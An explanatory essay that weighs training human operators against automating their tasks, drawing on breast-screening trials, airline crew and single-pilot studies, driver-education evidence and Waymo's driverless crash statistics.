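# Improving human operators or replacing them: two routes to safety

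## The choice between better operators and automation

People make many dangerous mistakes while doing skilled tasks such as driving a car, flying an airliner, reading an X-ray or deciding whether a violent video may stay online. A society can try to reduce these mistakes by helping the operator, the person who does the task or is responsible for it, perform better through training, rest and better staffing. It can instead give the task to a machine, fully or partly. Under full automation, the machine does the task within stated limits, without relying on a person to intervene in time. Under partial automation, the machine does much of the work, but a person must still monitor it, take over or make the decision.

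The United Kingdom faces this choice in breast screening. About 2.1 million women a year have a mammogram, a breast X-ray, and two expert readers judge each one (double reading), so the programme needs roughly 4.2 million readings a year. Fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (张, 2026).

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the country has 2,313 fewer full-time consultant radiologists than safe care requires, a shortfall of 32% across all of radiology, not just breast work. The College expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. It would like to train more people, and about eleven candidates compete for each first-year post, but training takes 5.8 years on average. Modelling that the College commissioned suggests that 10% more training places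 would close half the gap and save £100 million after ten years, compared with paying for outsourcing and overtime. This estimate depends on productivity also rising by 1.9% a year, and the College has an interest in the result.

The alternative is to have software read the mammograms. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that a £10 million trial called EDITH began in November 2026 and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three ways of reading, which the researchers assign at random to whole clinic days. On some days two experts read every image, as they do now. On others one expert reads first and the software replaces the second reader, looking for cancers the expert missed. On the remaining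 days the software reads first, then one expert reads each image with a low score and two read each image with a high score. The experts know the software's result when they read. Disagreements go to a third expert or a panel, and so does any image with a very high score. At least one person looks at every image in all three groups.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader, human or machine, performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader does not flag. Suppose 8 women in 1,000 have cancer. A reader who recalls 6 of the 8 has a sensitivity of 75%. If the same reader recalls 40 of the 992 healthy women, specificity is about 96%. EDITH's researchers are looking for at least one extra cancer found and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women.

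Both routes take years. A cancer that every reader missed is found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screen, so the trial's final analysis has to wait for a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. The researchers planned to recruit until the end of November 2028, so the full results will arrive in late 2031 at the earliest. A doctor who started radiology training in 2026 would qualify a few months after that. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, its response to the launch, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

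New South Wales already uses software in place of one of the two initial radiologists for every woman's first screening mammogram, Rough (2026) reports in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*. In *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women*, the NSW Government credits the software with a 20% drop in call-backs and no loss of cancer detection, and says one radiologist still reads every image. The UK National Screening Committee is more cautious and does not recommend AI in the national programme, as the radiology researcher Clarisse de Vries notes in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

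### How the four tasks differ

Breast screening is a fairly forgiving place to try out automation, because nothing has to happen within the minute. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that in a study of 9,266 current cases in London, the first human reader took 2.08 days on average to complete a reading and the software took 17.7 minutes. Most of those two days was presumably queueing. A driver whose car drifts towards a barrier has only a few seconds to react. Airline pilots at cruising height often have longer, though they cannot stop the plane while they think. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* recounts how a minor system failure disabled the autopilot on Air France flight 447 in mid-flight and the crew never regained control. All 228 people aboard died. Online content review falls somewhere in between, because a reviewer can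 take minutes or days over a post, but the post may be spreading in the meantime.

The tasks also differ in how often critical cases occur. Drivers and pilots encounter them without warning after long uneventful stretches, and screening radiologists encounter them in fewer than one image in a hundred. Content reviewers, however, may see disturbing material all day, because much of their queue consists of posts that software or users have already flagged.

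Operators have little to learn from if they do not hear about mistakes, and a programme cannot judge how well its software works without the same information. How soon mistakes come to light varies by field. A crash is obvious immediately, but a missed tumour may take years to appear, and by then the radiologist has read thousands of other images and may never hear about it. In content review there may never be a clear answer, because people disagree about whether a given post broke the rules.

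Finally, the jobs differ in who gets harmed. Pilots' mistakes endanger themselves and their passengers, and drivers' mistakes endanger themselves and everyone else on the road. Radiologists' mistakes harm patients, and content reviewers' mistakes harm users. Reviewing content can also harm the reviewer.

### Ways of dividing a task between person and machine

"Automation" covers several quite different arrangements, and much of the disagreement about it comes from treating them as one.

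| Arrangement | What the person does | In driving | In another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The whole task | Driving without aids | Two radiologists read a mammogram |
| Machine guarding a person | The whole task, while the machine warns or briefly intervenes | Automatic emergency braking | An alarm warns pilots that the ground is near |
| Both judging the same case | Reaches a verdict, which someone compares with the machine's | No standard equivalent | One radiologist and software read the same mammogram |
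| Person watching a machine | Supervises and takes over when needed | Level 2, and partly Level 3 | Pilots monitor the autopilot in cruise |
| Machine alone | Nothing that could prevent a failure in time | Level 4 | Software deletes a spam post before anyone reads it |

How radiologists and software are combined can matter as much as which software is used. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 55,581 women, compared three arrangements. Two radiologists together recalled 1,629 women for more tests, one radiologist plus software recalled 1,556, and software alone recalled 861, according to Healthcare in Europe. The same software therefore led to far fewer recalls when used without a radiologist. These counts don't show which arrangement was best, since a low count may mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers.

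The levels in the table come from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems that perform sustained driving into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving everywhere, in all conditions).

At Level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed, while the driver monitors it and remains fully responsible. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes the driver's job in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor."

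At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as dense traffic on a motorway. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. If the driver fails to respond, the car may fall back on something like stopping in its lane, according to ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international edition of the same standard. In rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, the driver may have to take over without a request, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, acknowledges in *Level 3 Automated Driving*. Level 3 is therefore still partial automation, though it requires a different kind of attention than Level 2 does.

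At Level 4 the car handles its own failures within a limited area, and the people inside are passengers. The usual example is a driverless taxi confined to one part of a city. This counts as full automation in the sense given above, although the standard uses the word "full" only for Level 5.

SAE International's levels of driving automation exclude emergency braking because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. The scale therefore omits one of the most familiar ways a machine can make a person safer. The levels also describe the role the design expects a person to play, regardless of what the person does, so someone who has stopped looking at the road is still classed as the driver.

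### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong when a person watches a machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was thinking mainly of chemical plants and similar industrial processes, though she took some examples from the cockpit.

Bainbridge argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and want to remove them from the system, but designers also make errors, which get built into the automation. She calls these errors a potentially major source of trouble, though she concedes that people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish because the figures are hard to interpret. Designers also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.

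Two tasks dominate what is left: monitoring the machine, and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Yet operators take over when something is already wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

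Taking over from automation also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this, but someone who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

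Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was close to impossible for a person. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen.

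She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training the people who stand by. This is contrary to the usual hope that automation will reduce the need for training.

The five-page paper reports no experiment of its own, so it gives reasons to expect trouble but does not measure how much. Not all of its points apply to every task. The point about knowing the current state of the process fits drivers and pilots well but radiologists poorly, because a mammogram does not change. The points about fading skill and about checking a machine that is usually right apply to all four tasks. Bainbridge still saw a need for automation. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought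 they should not build the plant.

### Naming and measuring the failures

Later researchers named the problems that Bainbridge described. A human backstop is the person relied on to catch a machine's failure before it does harm. Monitoring, checking, approving or overriding an AI system is usually called human oversight.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, usually because it has worked well for a long time. For example, a driver whose car has steered itself for a year without trouble starts answering messages at the wheel. Automation bias means trusting a machine's suggestion, or the absence of one, over other available evidence, as when a radiologist notices a faint shadow, sees that the software has marked nothing, and moves on. Automation bias is possible in EDITH's software-first group, since the experts know the software's verdict before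 they decide.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, a pilot who has left landings to the autopilot for years makes rough landings by hand. A trainee who has only read scans with the software's marks on them may never acquire the ability to read them unaided, which some writers call never-skilling.

The catch rate is the share of a machine's failures that the person overseeing it notices and corrects in time. If software misses ten cancers and the radiologist finds four of them, the catch rate is 40%. The person can also err by overruling a machine that was right, which is called a false override.

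The catch rate matters because a safer machine can make the whole system less safe if the backstop catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose a machine fails 10 times in 1,000 cases and the backstop catches 9 of those failures, so one gets through. If a better machine fails only 4 times in 1,000, but the backstop becomes less vigilant as a result and catches only half, two get through. These numbers are invented, and we would have to measure catch rates in real cars, cockpits and clinics to know whether they fall that steeply.

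### Three views of the choice

Some people would put the money into operators. They argue that many errors come from understaffing, tiredness or inadequate training, which an institution can fix, and that a skilled person can cope with a case no designer foresaw. The Royal College of Radiologists leans this way. It asks for more training places and points out that nearly three-quarters of the departments using AI to help interpret images report no effect on their workload. It also wants more spending on AI, but mainly for paperwork.

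Others would remove the human operator wherever the machine is good enough. A machine does not get drunk or drowsy, and if people make poor backups, keeping a person there reassures more than it protects. NHTSA describes the hope that higher levels of automation in cars would remove the human driver from the events that lead to a crash. It also stresses that the cars now on sale to the public still need the driver's full attention.

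The remaining view is that person and machine should share the task in a way that keeps the person working. Bainbridge considered computers that advise the operator, catch slips, or take on some of the work when the load is high. She cited experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. Drawing on other researchers, she added that a person sharing tasks with a computer must know which ones it is handling, and how.

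## The case for investing in human operators

People who favour investing in operators put great weight on unforeseen events, because designers can only automate responses to events they have imagined. In July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no working flight controls. They had no procedure to follow, because the designers had considered such a failure practically impossible. With help from a training captain who was aboard as a passenger, the crew worked out how to steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on the runway at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

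Accident statistics include the crashes operators cause but not the ones they prevent. Supporters of investing in operators think this makes operators look worse than they are. The complaint is fair, but nobody knows how many of the crashes operators prevent would also have been prevented by a machine.

Operators also improve when institutions invest in them through training, teamwork, rest rules and licensing. Airline pilots are the standard example, and their unions want to protect the two-pilot crew, which they see as the core of the system. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a press release from December 2026, the union leader Sara Nelson says "one pilot means no backup". The unions, which represent people whose jobs depend on the outcome, accept automation that supports two pilots but not automation that replaces one.

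### How airlines train and organise crews

Crew resource management (CRM) is training in how to use everyone and everything available in the cockpit, especially the other pilot. It grew out of accidents in which somebody aboard knew about a problem and the captain did not act on it. In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear fault until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but too mildly to change the captain's plan. NASA held a workshop on such accidents the following year, and airlines began developing courses on the problem.

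In these courses, captains practise asking for opinions before giving their own. Junior pilots practise raising a concern more and more firmly until someone deals with it. Crews also learn to divide the work so that one person always flies while the other handles the fault. For harder decisions, some airlines teach a fixed sequence called FORDEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. In 2014 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed 24 hours of initial CRM training for pilots who fly in crews and at least 8 for those who fly complex aircraft alone, according to Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*.

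Checklists help keep experts from forgetting steps they know well. In the cockpit, one pilot typically reads an item aloud, and the other looks at the switch or instrument and answers with its actual setting.

Simulators let crews practise engine fires and hydraulic failures that no airline would stage in a real aircraft, and European airlines check their pilots' proficiency every six months. But some of the benefit is limited to the exercises pilots expect. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure, sometimes as practised in training and sometimes as a surprise. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses varied much more when the events were unexpected, which weakens the case for valuing pilots mainly for their ability to cope with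 the unforeseen.

Finally, airlines have the pilots check each other. One flies and the other monitors, calling out any deviation and confirming important actions before they take effect. The second pilot also notices if the first falls ill. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a 1971 simulator study in which pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated.

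US accident records from 1980 to 1989 suggest how much a second pilot can matter. Rutten and colleagues report 51 cases in which a pilot on a scheduled airline flight became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways, and accident records may miss lone pilots who recovered in time, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot.

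### What the accident record can show

Flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines adopted these practices. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculated that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a roughly 39-fold improvement. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, about one per 5.8 million, but only one fatal accident in 2023, so a single year is a poor guide to the trend.

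Better training was not the only reason flying became safer. In the same decades, manufacturers introduced more reliable engines, better autopilots, alarms that warn of rising ground, and systems that guide converging aircraft away from each other. Air traffic control and weather forecasting also improved. Because training and equipment changed together, we cannot use the long-run trend to separate their effects.

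*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 direct evaluations of CRM. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and worked together better afterwards, but the evidence did not establish that it prevented accidents. Fatal crashes are so rare that a fair comparison of trained and untrained crews would require an enormous number of flights, and no airline would now agree to leave half its crews untrained.

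### Removing one pilot in cruise

A cleaner test would keep the aircraft the same and remove one pilot. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed something close to this, called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot monitors a highly automated aircraft in cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting, and the proposal is meant to reduce the number of pilots an airline needs. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether such operations could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

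Pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up fully before flying again. Under the new proposal, one pilot would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger of the two simulator studies, in which nine crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In one, a passenger became steadily more ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The first officer flew alone while the captain waited outside, supposedly resting. When the first officer called for help, the captain returned within about two minutes but could not take part in any decisions until 15 minutes after the call. The delay simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess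 and poor judgement that follow waking.

In 8 of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain, and in 4 of those 8 the choice changed after the captain returned to duty. One first officer chose a closed airport and noticed only while explaining the plan to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot during the hydraulic failure and discovered the mistake when an alarm sounded. Waiting could also be dangerous, as when one first officer kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could join the decision, although the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the 15-minute rule and started helping.

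Having two pilots did not guarantee a good answer either. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, which made the nearby runways look too short, so they flew about an extra hour to London. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had left it out on purpose.

The other study, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), looked at tiredness. Five crews came to an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours' sleep. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue during this stretch, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. They were not allowed coffee or snacks, which probably made their fatigue worse.

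For three of the crews, the researchers cut the rest short and set off an engine fire a few minutes after the first officer woke up. These crews carried out the urgent steps about as quickly as the two crews whose rest had ended on schedule. But one of the three first officers felt unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs. Speed may also be the wrong measure, since sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout, so the study cannot show whether the captains were tired from being alone or from the short night.

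Rutten and colleagues found no adequate replacement for several things the second pilot does. No available sensor detects a sick or drowsy pilot as reliably as a colleague in the next seat. Software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, but a person has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet. Healthy pilots also go to the toilet about every two hours, and a pilot flying alone cannot leave the seat.

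The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety, but they did not show that the arrangement is dangerous. Only 14 crews took part across the two studies, too few for statistics, and even those were hard to recruit, partly because the subject is politically sensitive among pilots. The manufacturers had also not disclosed how the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot would work, so a future cockpit might do better than the researchers could assume.

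EASA accepted the conclusion and wants the benefit of any new "smart cockpit" technology proven in two-pilot flying first. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

In May 2026, EASA's safety bulletin *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit throughout a flight. EASA had left the matter to airlines for the previous decade. The recommendation is not binding, and the second person may be a flight attendant, who can raise the alarm but cannot check the pilot's flying. The recommendation is partly meant to prevent a repeat of the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

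Extra training can make up for the lack of a second pilot only if someone checks that the training happens. The US Federal Aviation Administration used to exempt some pilots from the two-pilot requirement on certain Cessna Citations, which are small jets, if they completed special training. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew the exemptions in September 2026 after finding widespread noncompliance. The agency's head has since supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

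### Why lessons do less for drivers

Road safety also offers evidence for investing in people, but the measures that work best there mostly restrict risky driving and teach little skill.

Graduated licensing is one way to invest in human operators. New drivers first practise with a supervising adult, then drive alone but not late at night or with several friends in the car, and only later get a full licence. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Kelly Russell, Ben Vandermeer and Lisa Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies of such laws. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, and crashes with injuries by 21%. Governments did not introduce the laws at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

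Graduated licensing may also delay some fatal crashes rather than prevent them. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, by Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall (2011), compared US states over time. Where the rules were strict, 16-year-olds had 26% fewer fatal crashes but 18-year-olds had 12% more, perhaps because some of them had waited to get a licence and had less practice.

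Drink-driving enforcement has a similar record. In *The effects of drink-driving checkpoints on crashes*, Alena Erke, Charles Goldenbeld and Truls Vaa (2009) combined 40 studies and estimated that checkpoints cut alcohol-related crashes by at least 17%. Most of these studies compared crashes before and after a campaign. Checkpoints work largely by persuading people that the police will catch them if they drink and drive, so they can reduce crashes without improving anyone's driving skill.

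Driver education has been tested more rigorously, with weaker results. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan, 2001) reviewed three randomised trials with nearly 18,000 pupils in total. It found that the lessons led teenagers to get their licences earlier, and found no evidence that the lessons reduced crashes. Courses for people who already drive do little better. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Katharine Ker and colleagues, 2005) pooled randomised trials with more than 300,000 drivers and estimated a 2% reduction in crash risk, too small to distinguish from no effect.

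Training helps pilots much more than drivers, partly because airlines select their pilots and can dismiss those who fall short, whereas nearly every adult expects to be allowed to drive. Pilots also have to prove their skills again every few months, but most drivers pass one test and may go decades without another. Pilots fly with a colleague beside them and a recorder running, while nobody checks whether a driver alone in a car is doing what the instructor taught.

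Many crashes come from speeding, drinking or using a phone, and drivers usually know these things are dangerous. More skill can even encourage them to take risks. Alf Glad found in a 1988 evaluation that young men had more crashes on slippery roads after Norway made training on such roads compulsory. The course had probably made them overconfident.

### Practice and second readers in mammography

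Radiologists are closer to pilots, since they are a small profession with long training and formal standards. Practice requirements vary widely. The UK screening programme expects each reader to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while US rules require 960 over two years.

Laura Esserman and colleagues (2002), in *Improving the Accuracy of Mammography*, gave British and American radiologists the same set of test images. They compared the groups at a specificity of 90%, so that none could find more cancers just by flagging more women. The British radiologists found about 79% of the cancers. The Americans who read the most mammograms found about 76%, and those who read the fewest, 100 a month or less, found about 65%.

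The pattern is less clear in ordinary practice. Diana Buist and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, followed 120 radiologists who read nearly 784,000 mammograms. The busier radiologists raised fewer false alarms but detected about the same share of cancers as the others. Good readers may also get more work, so neither study proves that reading more images makes an individual radiologist better.

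British readers also get feedback on their judgements by working through test cases with known answers and reviewing cancers that earlier screening missed. The benefit of this feedback is hard to isolate because the programmes that provide it also tend to require high reading volumes.

The value of a second reader is easier to measure. If two readers each found 75% of cancers and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 6% (0.25 × 0.25), and together they would find 94%. Real pairs gain much less, because a cancer that is hard for one radiologist to see is usually hard for the other. In *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008), Paul Taylor and Henry Potts combined studies of double reading in which a further opinion settled disagreements. Double reading of this kind raised the odds of detecting a cancer by about 8% and lowered the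 odds of recalling a woman by about 6%. Adding a reader without a way to settle disagreements tends to increase recalls, so the second reader's value depends partly on how the programme combines the two opinions.

### Do human gains level off?

Critics argue that the gains from investing in people level off while the costs continue. Training does not prevent fatigue, and rest rules only partly prevent it. According to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, more than three-quarters of some 7,200 pilots told the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, that they had experienced microsleeps. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. But in a separate survey for the EASA research, Rutten and colleagues found that pilots noticed a subtly impaired colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, a figure that excludes cases nobody noticed.

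Human skill is also expensive to reproduce. Every new radiologist needs the same years of training, whereas a program that reads images well can read another one for very little money.

Supporters reply that a well-trained person can still do better in better conditions. A hospital can hire enough staff and tell readers about their mistakes, and an airline can write less tiring rosters. They also think critics overstate the savings from automation. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new systems, procedures and training before letting one pilot fly alone in cruise, and to save nothing unless regulators also allowed longer working hours.

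The amount spent on each operator matters less when that operator serves many people. An airline can spread a second pilot's salary over hundreds of passengers, but an hour with a driving instructor improves at most one driver, and the trials suggest that it often fails to do so. Licensing rules and roadside checks make drivers safer for less money, but they still leave tired or distracted people at the wheel.

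## The case for taking the human out of the task

Full automation would remove the risk of a tired or distracted driver, because a computer monitors the road as closely in the tenth hour as in the first. It can still make mistakes, but engineers can study a mistake and send the correction to every car in the fleet, whereas what one driver learns from a near miss usually doesn't reach other drivers.

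Supporters also argue that removing the operator removes the takeover problem that Bainbridge described. If nobody is there to step in, the designers have to make the machine handle its own failures, usually by stopping somewhere safe. Stopping safely is much easier for a taxi on a city street than for an airliner.

If machines already drive better than people, waiting for perfect ones means more people die. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument works only if the cars are safer, and Waymo has published more evidence on that than anyone else.

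### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo runs taxis in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company's safety data page compares these cars' crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of fault.

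| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and that Waymo's cars had 3. Because 3 is such a small count, the true average could be as high as about 9 by the usual statistics for rare events, which would still be 85% below the human benchmark.

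The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, a 96% reduction. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48%, presumably because careful driving does less to stop other drivers from hitting a car from behind.

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash reports and state estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where the taxis operate, and leave out freeways. Because some areas are more dangerous than others, they weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. If Waymo did 30% of its driving in a busy city centre, the centre's crash rate would make up 30% of the benchmark.

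They also count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so comparing its record with the rate of one per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. Waymo has to tell federal regulators about even minor contact, but NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes by a factor of about 1.5. Without this correction, its advantage would shrink from 82% to roughly 74%. Waymo does not make this correction to the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so those rates may be a little too low.

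### How far the comparison can be trusted

Waymo is assessing its own safety record, though its method has at least passed peer review. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the company's researchers applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Anyone can download the list of crashes and match it to federal records, although the mileage comes from the company. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations and point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

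Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, has come closest to an outside check of Waymo's safety, though it worked with Waymo. It compared claims that other people made for damage or injury, which reflect blame better than crash counts do. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. It had 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

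Another objection is that the average driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo has a model of how a sober, attentive driver would respond in a given emergency, but it cannot turn the model into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Careful drivers presumably come closer to Waymo's safety record than the average driver does, but to match it they would need about one-twentieth of the average rate of serious crashes. Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of US road deaths, so removing them from the benchmark would leave most of the gap.

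A driverless car also carries one fewer person who could be injured, and sometimes carries nobody. This must lower the injury figures somewhat, but it cannot explain the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used the US average at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

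Suppose a driverless fleet has exactly that death rate, and call the rate per mile *r*. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives

*n* = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Driving 275 million miles without a death is enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving fleet's death rate is no higher than the average for human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

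Waymo has come within 4 million miles of that distance, but the calculation requires that nobody dies, and people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck him or her. Waymo's driving did not obviously cause either death, but the human average also includes deaths in crashes that a driver was involved in and did not cause.

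Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because it considers the mileage too small for a firm comparison. If those two deaths were the only ones, the rate would be 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 2.7. The fleet could therefore be more than ten times safer than the national average or more than twice as dangerous. To show that it is no worse than average, it would need to drive about 578 million miles in total without another death. At its spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, that would take another year and a half.

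Even then the comparison would be rough. The national average includes fast rural roads, where people die more often per mile than in cities, so a city taxi should have a lower death rate. But the counting method would work against Waymo, because the national figure counts each death once, however many cars were in the crash, while Waymo's tally would count a death in full even if its car was one of six involved.

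Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of real-world miles with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but it depends on how accurately the company simulated what everyone else would have done.

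### Dangerous driving that injures nobody

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, and federal investigators have found a good deal of it. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in which Waymo's cars broke this rule. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

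NHTSA began looking into the problem in October 2025. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November and filed a formal recall in December. In November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. It had opened a separate investigation in January, after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

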